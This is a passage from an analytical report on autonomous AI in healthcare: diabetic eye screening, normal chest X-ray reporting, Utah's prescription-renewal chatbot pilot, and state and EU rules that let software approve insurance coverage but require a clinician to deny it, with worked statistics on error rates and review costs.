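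But hospitals can save much of that time without removing every reviewer. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and a person still read each exam. Removing reviewers also won't fix delays with other causes, such as the missing letters and unfinished portal in Medicare's pilot.

A broader 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better when each handled different parts of a task. They warn that dividing the work may not be the cause, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

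Dividing the work also requires choosing which cases a doctor sees. In the example above, 4 of the 20 severe errors are outside the 1,000 cases the doctor reviews, so the doctor cannot catch them. If the AI estimates the risk itself, it may rate a dangerous case as safe for the same reason it misdiagnosed it. A hospital could look for such mistakes by having doctors regularly decide a random sample of the remaining cases without seeing the AI's answer. This would also help doctors keep some of the diagnostic skill they might otherwise lose.

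### From diagnosis to insurance

These trials provide little support for removing reviewers from insurance decisions, because none tested whether software applies a plan's coverage rules correctly. An insurer also chooses how certain its software must be to approve a request.

Suppose a program reviews 1,000 requests and estimates that each has an 80% chance of qualifying for coverage, and 800 of them do qualify. If the insurer approves every request with a chance above 50%, it approves all 1,000, and 200 of those approvals are wrong. If it requires a 90% chance, it denies all 1,000, and 800 of those denials are wrong. The program's estimates are equally accurate in both cases. A better program could make both kinds of error less common, but an insurer that wanted to save money could still set a high threshold.

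Accurate predictions can also serve the wrong purpose, as when hospitals used Optum's cost score to decide who needed help. An insurer could train a model to predict which patients won't appeal and use it to choose whose claims to deny, and more wrongful denials would stand as the model became more accurate.

OECD's *Mark Cuban Warns of AI-Driven Adversarial Arms Race in US Healthcare* (2026) summarizes Cuban's warning that insurers use AI to delay or deny claims and hospitals use it to fight back, which raises costs and worsens care for patients and doctors. Better diagnosis does not answer his objection to how insurers use AI. A hospital that adopts a poor diagnostic system may notice when patients return sicker or later tests contradict it. An insurer gets much less feedback from a wrongful denial, because most patients don't appeal and the money it saves looks like success.

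When a reviewer adds no accuracy, removing the reviewer from a hospital saves time that doctors can spend on other patients. Removing one from an insurer also eliminates a review cost that discourages denials, as PxDx did for Cigna's small claims.

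## Diagnosis and prescription renewal with no clinician

Regulators have let software make a few medical decisions without a clinician examining each case. In the United States, a program can diagnose diabetic eye disease in a clinic that has no eye doctor. In Europe, another program can report some chest X-rays as normal before a radiologist sees them. Utah plans to let a chatbot renew prescriptions by itself, but physicians were still checking every renewal in August 2026.

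### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, which many miss. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage in primary care clinics. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the retinal image.

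A staff member with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each eye. The software prompts the operator to retake any unclear images, then looks for signs of damage such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. If the combined findings indicate "more than mild" disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should come back in 12 months. Patients whose images remain unreadable should also see a specialist. The authorization covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease.

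The FDA relied on a company-funded trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs for the AI, and trained photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes. Experts at a separate reading center graded the detailed images, which gave the researchers an independent standard for judging the AI's results.

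The system's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 87.2%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared, was 90.7%. Both figures beat targets set before the trial (85% and 82.5%), though the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. About 4% of patients had images the software couldn't read. For 1,000 patients with readable images, those rates would produce these results:

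| | If 24% have the disease, as in the trial | If 10% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 209 | 87 |
| Missed | 31 | 13 |
| Correctly told to return in a year | 689 | 816 |
| Referred unnecessarily | 71 | 84 |

In the second group, nearly half the referrals are unnecessary, but each leads only to an extra eye exam. The 13 missed patients matter more, because they leave believing their eyes are fine. The next screening may catch many of them, since the disease usually develops slowly. Doctors miss cases too. In a 2002 comparison of screening methods by Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues, an ophthalmologist's direct examination found only 34% of the patients who needed referral according to detailed photographs.

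The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as instructed. The clinic is still responsible for its own tasks, such as telling the patient about a referral. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted the principle that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses.

Later evidence suggests the main benefit is that more people get screened. In a trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had the AI exam at their diabetes clinic or got a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. The participants were 8 to 21 years old, younger than the FDA's authorization allows, and the trial measured whether they completed exams, not whether the exams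 protected their eyesight. Few clinics used such systems in the early years. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large US claims database and found only about 15,000 claims for autonomous eye screening over five and a half years.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes a final report only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

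Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested AI software on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Thoracic radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software correctly set aside 1,090 of these for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The hospitals' ordinary reports had identified 72% of the abnormal X-rays, perhaps partly because radiologists don't always mention findings they consider unimportant.

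The 99.1% figure makes the software's unsupervised reports look safer than they would be. It would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, and 10 of those (about 8%) were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. That error rate is high partly because 72% of the patients had something wrong, and would probably be lower in a healthier group. The software would also have saved little work, since it could have correctly reported only 120 of the 1,529 X-rays by itself.

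New European Union product liability rules may make it easier to establish responsibility for a missed finding. The rules, which are due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, explicitly treat software as a product, so an injured patient can seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

### How Utah's chatbot renews a prescription

In January 2026 Utah announced what it called the first state-approved program to let AI take part legally in decisions on prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state's partner, Doctronic, already ran a health chatbot and a video service staffed by doctors. Utah's AI office can temporarily waive rules for companies testing a product, and it agreed not to enforce the rule that only a licensed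 professional may authorize a renewal.

The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 drugs. They range from mild ones such as vitamin D and melatonin to blood thinners, antidepressants and drugs for diabetes and heart failure. The chatbot can extend an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and a patient can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

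The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. After that, the chatbot works through eight subjects:

- the drug's exact name, dose, frequency and method of taking it
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- side effects
- interactions with other drugs and supplements
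- recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due
- allergies
- symptoms of the condition or caused by the drug

A case goes to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case is complex, or there are signs that the drug is causing harm. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

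These questions depend on what the patient knows and reports. A patient may not know that a kidney test is overdue, or may forget to mention a supplement. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state's later slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list improved records requirements among the changes to the pilot.

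*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug on Doctronic's list. The study did not test Doctronic's system, which may do better.

### What 250 checked renewals can show

The contract set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician would review each renewal afterward. From then on, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later tightened the first phase to require 250 checked prescriptions for each group of drugs. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the contract, physicians will check at least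 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs can move to the second phase.

This change matters because 250 cases can't rule out rare mistakes. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 clean cases the limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals per 100,000. With a single total for all drugs, most of the 250 might also have been for common blood pressure pills, leaving blood thinners almost untested.

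The evidence Doctronic cited beforehand was a study of 500 urgent care video visits, co-written by the company's founders. Its AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The study was not about renewals, which require noticing when a long-standing drug has become unsafe, a different task from diagnosing a new cough.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe. Converted to 1,000 requests, they were:

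| Chatbot's decision | Requests | First physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | Agreed with 655, wanted more information on 65 |
| Send to a doctor | 280 | Agreed with 193, considered 87 overly cautious |

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the chatbot had asked enough. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But this review could only raise the figure, because the second physician did not check the 655 cases the first had approved, which might have included some that the first should have questioned. Even at 97%, about 22 of the 720 renewals would have gone to a pharmacy although both physicians wanted more information.

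The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were checking a recommendation the system had already made, which risks automation bias. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide the same cases without seeing the chatbot's answer. The state says an independent evaluation has begun. It also says physicians agree with the chatbot as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the physicians and the chatbot could all miss something the chatbot didn't ask about.

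Utah has been stricter with a later pilot. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet those thresholds. Doctronic's contract names physician agreement as a benchmark but doesn't give a number.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, though the state said other safeguards would block controlled drugs. The state has since removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for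 headaches) from the list. Because physicians approved every renewal during this period, the lack of incidents shows little about how the chatbot would perform without them.

### Objections from doctors

In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of it only after launch, and that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that judgment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

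The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. Their reply answers the concern about patients in the first phase but not the concern about later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

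The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that a system is safe, because an evaluation also has to look for important problems the system missed and for worse results in some groups of patients. It opposed any move to unsupervised renewals without independent evidence. An August editorial, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, similarly accepts supervised use in some settings but not autonomous prescribing.

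*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors often use an expiring prescription to bring a patient in for a checkup. A patient who renews online might miss the visit at which a doctor would have found another problem. But some patients stop taking a drug because they can't get an appointment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The pilot does not yet show which effect is larger, because the state has put off most measurements of benefit until later phases.

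### Who pays if a renewal causes harm

At launch, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Utah now says that companies in its pilots can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. Insurance from another company protects patients better than self-insurance, because a self-insured startup could run out of money paying a large claim.

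A licensed physician's name also appears on every renewal. In the later phases, that physician may never have seen the request, much like the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches. The contract protects these physicians from state discipline if they serve only as the named prescriber and rely on the AI. Patients can still sue, but Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

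### Federal law and newer pilots

In July 2026, state and federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA is supposed to regulate AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's chatbot does. The company's executives consider the chatbot part of medical practice and therefore a matter for the states. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

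A House bill introduced in January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorized the product. The FDA requirement would add the federal check that the eye screening system went through. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services at the state level.

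Utah has also gone beyond renewals by letting Nolla Health's system diagnose mild acne in adults and choose a cream or gel for it. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. The company can ask to move past this stage only if the physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has never missed an automatic exclusion, such as pregnancy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end in October unless the state extended it.

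### The same conditions applied to a coverage denial

The three systems share several conditions that a typical coverage denial lacks:

| | Eye screening | Normal chest X-rays | Utah renewals | Coverage denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One disease | One finding: normal | Repeating an existing prescription | Thousands of services |
| Test of the answer | Experts grade better images | Specialists reread the X-ray | Physicians review the case | Reviewers compare the records with the plan's rules |
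| Doubtful cases | Go to an eye specialist | Go to a radiologist | Go to a physician | Often stay denied unless someone appeals |
| Who pays for a mistake | The maker, if the clinic follows instructions | Possibly the maker, under the new EU rules | The company or its insurer, though courts have not tested this | Usually the patient or provider, unless an appeal succeeds |

A false all-clear from the eye test or a false "normal" X-ray can keep a patient from getting care, just as a wrongful insurance denial can. After a trial measured that risk for eye screening, regulators accepted it because many of the patients would otherwise have had no exam.

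Some denials could meet the first two conditions. Whether a claim is a duplicate is a narrow question with a clear answer. The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage showed that in many cases physicians can determine from the records and the rules whether care was medically necessary. An insurer could test its software against physicians' decisions before using it and publish the results. The renewal decisions in Utah may be harder to test, since physicians there often disagreed about how much information was enough.

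An error rate that is acceptable for a referral may be far too high for a denial. Suppose software as accurate as the eye test reviewed 1,000 coverage requests, of which 920 met the rules and 80 did not. It would correctly deny 70 requests and wrongly deny 86, so more than half its denials would be mistakes. If it instead sent those 156 requests to a person who examined them properly, as the eye test sends patients to a specialist, most of the 86 would only be delayed.

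Doctronic charges patients about $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026), which gives it an incentive to approve too many, whereas an insurer saves money by denying coverage. A patient harmed by a bad renewal could sue for the injury. In most employer plans, however, federal law limits a patient who successfully sues over a denial to the benefit the plan should have paid, and sometimes legal fees, even if the delay made the illness worse.

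## Laws that let software approve but require a person to deny

In a growing number of US states, an insurer's software can approve a coverage request by itself, but a clinician must make any denial for lack of medical necessity. This rule fits how most insurers say they already work, since far more of them told regulators they were using or considering AI for approvals than for denials.

Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches even though California already required a licensed professional to make them. The value of the newer laws therefore depends on what they require the clinician to do.

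### Four state laws

| State | Rule for denials based on medical necessity | Can software recommend a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | "Only a clinical peer" may make one | Yes, it can refer a case for possible denial |
| California | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care | Not stated, but it must not "supplant" the clinician's decision |
| Arizona | A medical director must "individually review" each one | Yes, if the director does not rely on it alone |
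| Texas | Software may not make one "wholly or partly" | Unclear |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Utilization review program registration* is the clearest version. It lets accredited software certify by itself that a service is medically necessary, but requires a clinical peer, roughly a professional in the field that normally treats the condition, to make any denial. A companion section, *Health care services appeals, complaints, and external independent reviews*, requires another clinical peer to decide any appeal. Physicians with relevant board certifications must also set the software's criteria and verify that its results match them, before new criteria go into use and after anyone finds an error. A check like that might have caught the miscoding of cerebral palsy in Arkansas before the state cut anyone's care hours.

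The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program is not AI. It covers reviews before, during and after treatment. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software can't rely solely on data about groups. Regulators can inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy. An insurer that denies a request must give the doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. Regulators can fine a health plan for each failure, and a willful violation is a crime.

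California's text is less clear about approvals. It bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, but the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. Read literally, that phrase would include a decision to approve.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since mid-2026, does not mention AI. It requires the medical director to review each case using "independent medical judgment", and the director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", whether a nurse or a program. An earlier House version would have barred AI from denying claims, but legislators dropped that wording. Medical directors previously had to sign every written denial of prior authorization, according to a summary published by the Arizona Legislature (2025). The state ended that requirement in September 2025, but insurers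 must still record who was responsible, as ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains. Signing 50 denials in 10 seconds is harder to reconcile with the new duty to review each case than with the old signature requirement.

The Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 815* (2025) by 30 votes to 0 in the Senate and 116 to 13 in the House. A committee draft would have stopped software from suggesting, recommending or assisting with a denial, and would have made insurers tell patients whether they had used AI, but the final law contains neither provision. Supporters of the law could still argue that a program has "partly" made a denial if a doctor follows its recommendation. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) interprets the law as allowing AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, whereas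 the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* interprets it as banning denials without human oversight.

### How many states have the rule

At least 13 states have passed laws that require a person to make or review denials based on medical necessity. Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas did so in 2024 and 2025. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Minnesota, Utah and Washington followed in 2026. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027, and the other ten are in force.

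Published counts differ because they include different laws. KFF counted nine states in April 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists them. The list omits Arizona, presumably because its law does not mention AI. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts "more than a dozen", including Connecticut but not Minnesota, which appears in Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Manatt also counts 33 new state laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026, but most concern other subjects, such as chatbots and therapy.

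Several newer laws prohibit AI only from being the "sole" basis for a denial. Iowa, for example, explicitly allows AI to conduct the first review of a request, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A qualified person must make the denial, but an insurer could argue that any human involvement, however brief, means AI was not the sole basis.

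### Medicare Advantage and employers' plans

Medicare Advantage has had a federal version of the rule since January 2024. Insurers must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances, and a health professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) says that software can assist with these decisions. In an example that closely resembles the allegations about nH Predict, software may predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but the insurer can't end coverage based on that prediction alone, and someone must reassess the patient first.

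Under the same memo, an insurer can add criteria supported by published evidence where Medicare's own are incomplete, but must post them on a free public website. Software may not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones as it learns. In November 2024, CMS proposed also requiring insurers to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system makes the decision, but it left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

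Medicaid's rules for private plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make denials, but do not mention AI.

The largest gap is in employer coverage. Most workers with this coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims and usually hires an insurer to process them. KFF explains that the federal benefits law ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance law and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software does the reviewing. Illinois exempts self-funded plans but applies its rules to the companies that review claims for them, though courts might reject this approach. States have more freedom as employers, and in September 2026 Connecticut announced AI rules for its own employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026,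 *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Private employers could put similar terms in their contracts with insurers.

Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge is voluntary, and the industry's trade groups said insurers already met this standard. In January 2026 Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a House committee that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. An insurer could keep both commitments while using a program like PxDx, as long as a doctor signed the result and the insurer did not call the program AI.

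### Federal attempts to override state laws

Insurers and their trade groups object to different rules in each state, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. After Congress declined to ban such laws in 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge those it considered excessive. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that this power generally belongs to Congress and that a state challenging the order would probably win.

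The main test so far came in Colorado, where the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over a broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department supported xAI, and a federal court suspended enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one, but it also passed its separate law on insurers' use of AI. According to Manatt Health, by the end of July the Justice Department had taken no other action under the order, and the Commerce Department had not published a review of state AI laws that was due in March.

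The administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection to the states. A draft House bill released in June would override state laws on how companies develop AI models, but it seems unlikely to affect rules about who may deny a claim. In November, Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal framework. None of the three major bills on advanced AI before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

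If Congress eventually overrides state AI laws, Arizona's law has the best chance of surviving because it regulates how a medical director reviews a denial, whatever tools the insurer uses.

### The European rules

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The limits are tighter for decisions based on health data. The American laws require a clinician to act before the denial, whereas in Europe the patient may have to ask for human intervention afterward.

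European law partly addresses human review that is only nominal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score, as the German company SCHUFA does for lenders, can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an insurer that nearly always followed its software's recommendations could not avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off.

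The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including testing, record-keeping and oversight by people who are aware of automation bias. The Act's high-risk list covers software that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or health services. Formulas like those in Arkansas and Idaho would probably qualify, but private insurers' claims decisions are not listed as such. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment passed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027.

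### Why a denial deserves more protection

State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law, pointed out that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. If a patient does not appeal, a wrongful denial usually stands, and the patient bears the whole loss. The cost of a wrongful approval is shared by everyone in the plan, so one unnecessary $1,500 scan costs each member of a 100,000-member plan 1.5 cents.

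The difference can be expressed as a rule for when to deny. Let p be the chance that a request meets the plan's rules, D the harm of a wrongful denial and A the harm of a wrongful approval. On average, denying the request does harm of p × D, and approving it does harm of (1 − p) × A. Denying is better only if:

p < A ÷ (A + D)

If a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval are equally bad, the insurer should deny requests that have less than a 50% chance of qualifying. If a wrongful denial is four times as bad, it should deny only those with less than a 20% chance. But an insurer that considered only its own money would give wrongful denials very little weight, because most patients don't appeal, and would deny almost anything it was not sure it had to cover. Requiring a clinician makes denials more expensive and, if the review is real, gives someone a chance to consider how a wrongful denial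 would harm the patient.

This argument has limits. Wrongful approvals add up, and 10,000 unnecessary scans would cost each member of that plan $150. Some wrongful approvals also injure patients. An unnecessary spinal operation may do more harm than a month's delay in getting a necessary one, so A can be larger than D. A state could also require human approval for a short list of risky procedures.

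### Approval without a person

The main benefit of letting software approve requests is speed. In their 2025 pledge, insurers set a goal of issuing at least 80% of electronic approvals immediately in 2027, if the doctor has sent all the necessary records. The Massachusetts tool that CMS cited in planning WISeR could already process 88% of hip and knee requests in real time. Executives at nearly every major health insurer also told Wall Street analysts that using AI for coverage decisions would save money, according to KFF Health News.

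Letting software approve requests could save clinicians a lot of time because most requests are approved. Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 49 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million. At ten minutes per request, clinicians would spend about 8 million hours reviewing the approvals and about 680,000 hours reviewing the denials. Leaving the approvals to software gives them more time for cases in which they could prevent a wrongful denial.

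Fast approvals by software can still be wrong, but an insurer can check them by having people review a random sample. If nearly all requests for a service pass, the insurer could also stop requiring permission for it, which would save time for both doctors and the insurer.

Lemonade, an American company that insures renters, homes and pets, has automated claims outside health care. A customer describes the loss to a chatbot, and software checks the claim against the policy and looks for signs of fraud. In 2016 the company publicized a claim for a stolen coat that it had paid in three seconds. In its 2020 prospectus, it said the chatbot paid or declined about a third of claims without human involvement.

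The following year, Lemonade was criticized for saying that its software looked for signs of fraud in customers' videos. It replied that it never let AI reject claims. That is consistent with the automatic refusals described in its prospectus only if fixed rules made them, for example when a loss was smaller than the deductible. Lemonade's stated policy on AI is therefore the one-way rule, even though wrongly refusing to pay for a coat does much less harm than wrongly refusing to pay for surgery. Immediate payments are also good publicity, so a company can have commercial reasons to automate approvals and leave refusals to people.

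### Ways around the rule

The most obvious weakness is that the clinician may sign a denial without properly reviewing it. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a person to sign off on the software's decisions but doesn't define how much review is enough. Over time, he said, people tend to accept whatever the computer suggests. California and Arizona come closest to defining enough review, by listing what the clinician must consider and requiring individual review. But none of the four laws in the table sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to record which documents the clinician opened.

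The software also decides which requests the clinician sees. Suppose 920 of 1,000 requests meet the rules. The software correctly approves 850 and refers the other 150, of which 70 meet the rules and 80 don't. If the clinician assumes the software had good reason to refer these requests and denies them all, 70 of the 150 denials (47%) will be wrong, yet the insurer can still say that a person made every denial. A regulator could test for this by having the insurer mix some requests that the software would have approved into the clinician's files. If the clinician denied many of those too, it would suggest that the clinician was denying requests just because they had been referred.

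Referral to a clinician also takes time. If the software approves one patient's scan in seconds but another patient waits days for a clinician, the software has arguably caused a delay, which California prohibits. The state limits such delays by requiring an insurer that has the information it needs to decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

The largest exception is for denials that insurers classify as administrative. KFF notes that most of the state laws apply only to decisions about medical necessity, not to whether the plan excludes a service. Medical necessity accounts for only about 5% of the reasons for Marketplace denials, so software could still make most of those denials without a person. Many of them involve simple questions, but an insurer could also avoid review by a clinician by describing a clinical dispute as "insufficient documentation".

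Insurers can also pay less without denying a claim. In downcoding, an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, such as a short visit instead of a long one. Indiana now prohibits insurers from downcoding based on AI alone, and Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision starting in 2028.

### The cost of ten minutes per denial

If a doctor spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 4.1 million prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, the reviews would take about 683,000 hours, or the work of about 380 doctors at 1,800 hours a year each. At $150 an hour, each review would cost $25 and all of them would cost about $103 million, or roughly $3 a year for each of the program's approximately 33 million members.

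The true cost could be higher, because clinicians would also review some requests that they went on to approve, and some files would take longer than ten minutes:

| Requests reviewed | At 10 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 million (all end in denial) | $103 million | $308 million |
| 8.2 million (half end in denial) | $205 million | $615 million |

Even the highest figure is less than $20 per member. The additional cost would be smaller, since insurers already have to pay professionals to review these denials. However, the estimate leaves out denials of payment after treatment. These were about 13 times as common as denials of prior authorization in the week that the inspector general audited in 2019, though many did not involve a clinical question.

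These figures weaken the argument that real review costs too much. They also show that its cost would discourage few denials. Cigna expected to save about $135 each time it denied a nerve test, so it would still have saved about $110 after paying for a $25 review. For a $20,000 operation, $25 is negligible. Ten minutes of review would therefore protect patients mainly when the clinician noticed a mistake and was willing to overrule the software.

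### Alternatives to mandatory review

A minimum review time would be easy to add to the existing laws and would stop doctors from signing denials in batches. Regulators could enforce it with the insurer's computer logs. But a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and a ten-minute minimum, for example, may be too long for a simple request and far too short for a patient with years of records. Regulators would learn more from logs of which documents doctors opened and which recommendations they overruled.

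Random audits would measure how often denials are wrong, however the insurer made them. Suppose outside physicians re-examined 400 randomly chosen denials from each insurer. If 13% were wrong, as in the inspector general's audit of prior authorization, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. At three hours of physicians' time per file and $150 an hour, the audit would cost about $180,000 per insurer. Auditing 15 large insurers would cost $2.7 million, a small fraction of the cost of a ten-minute review of every denial. The auditors could also examine administrative denials, which the one-way rule doesn't cover. But an audit finds errors only after patients have lost care, and it directly helps only the patients in the sample.

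States have begun to require insurers to report some figures. Insurers in Washington must report what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI assisted. Insurers in Utah must publish their approval and denial statistics, and insurers in Maryland must report denials every quarter so that the state can investigate sharp increases. None of these figures is an error rate, and an insurer that reports that AI assisted 90% of its denials could have been right every time. Published error rates would let employers and patients compare insurers, but only if independent auditors calculated them in the same way.

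Penalties would give insurers a financial reason to avoid mistakes. As the Cigna figures showed, a penalty for each denial reversed on appeal would have to be large. It could also discourage insurers from reversing their own denials, and Medicare Advantage insurers now reverse most of those that patients and doctors appeal to them. Penalizing only reversals by independent reviewers would reduce that risk.

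Basing the penalty on the audit would avoid both problems. Medicare already estimates some overpayments to doctors and hospitals by examining a sample of claims and applying the result to the rest. A regulator could do the same with denials. If an insurer issued 100,000 denials that saved it an average of $1,000 each, and auditors found that 13% of a sample were wrong, it would owe about $13 million, whether or not anyone had appealed. To allow for chance, the regulator could use the low end of the estimate, about 10%, and charge $10 million.

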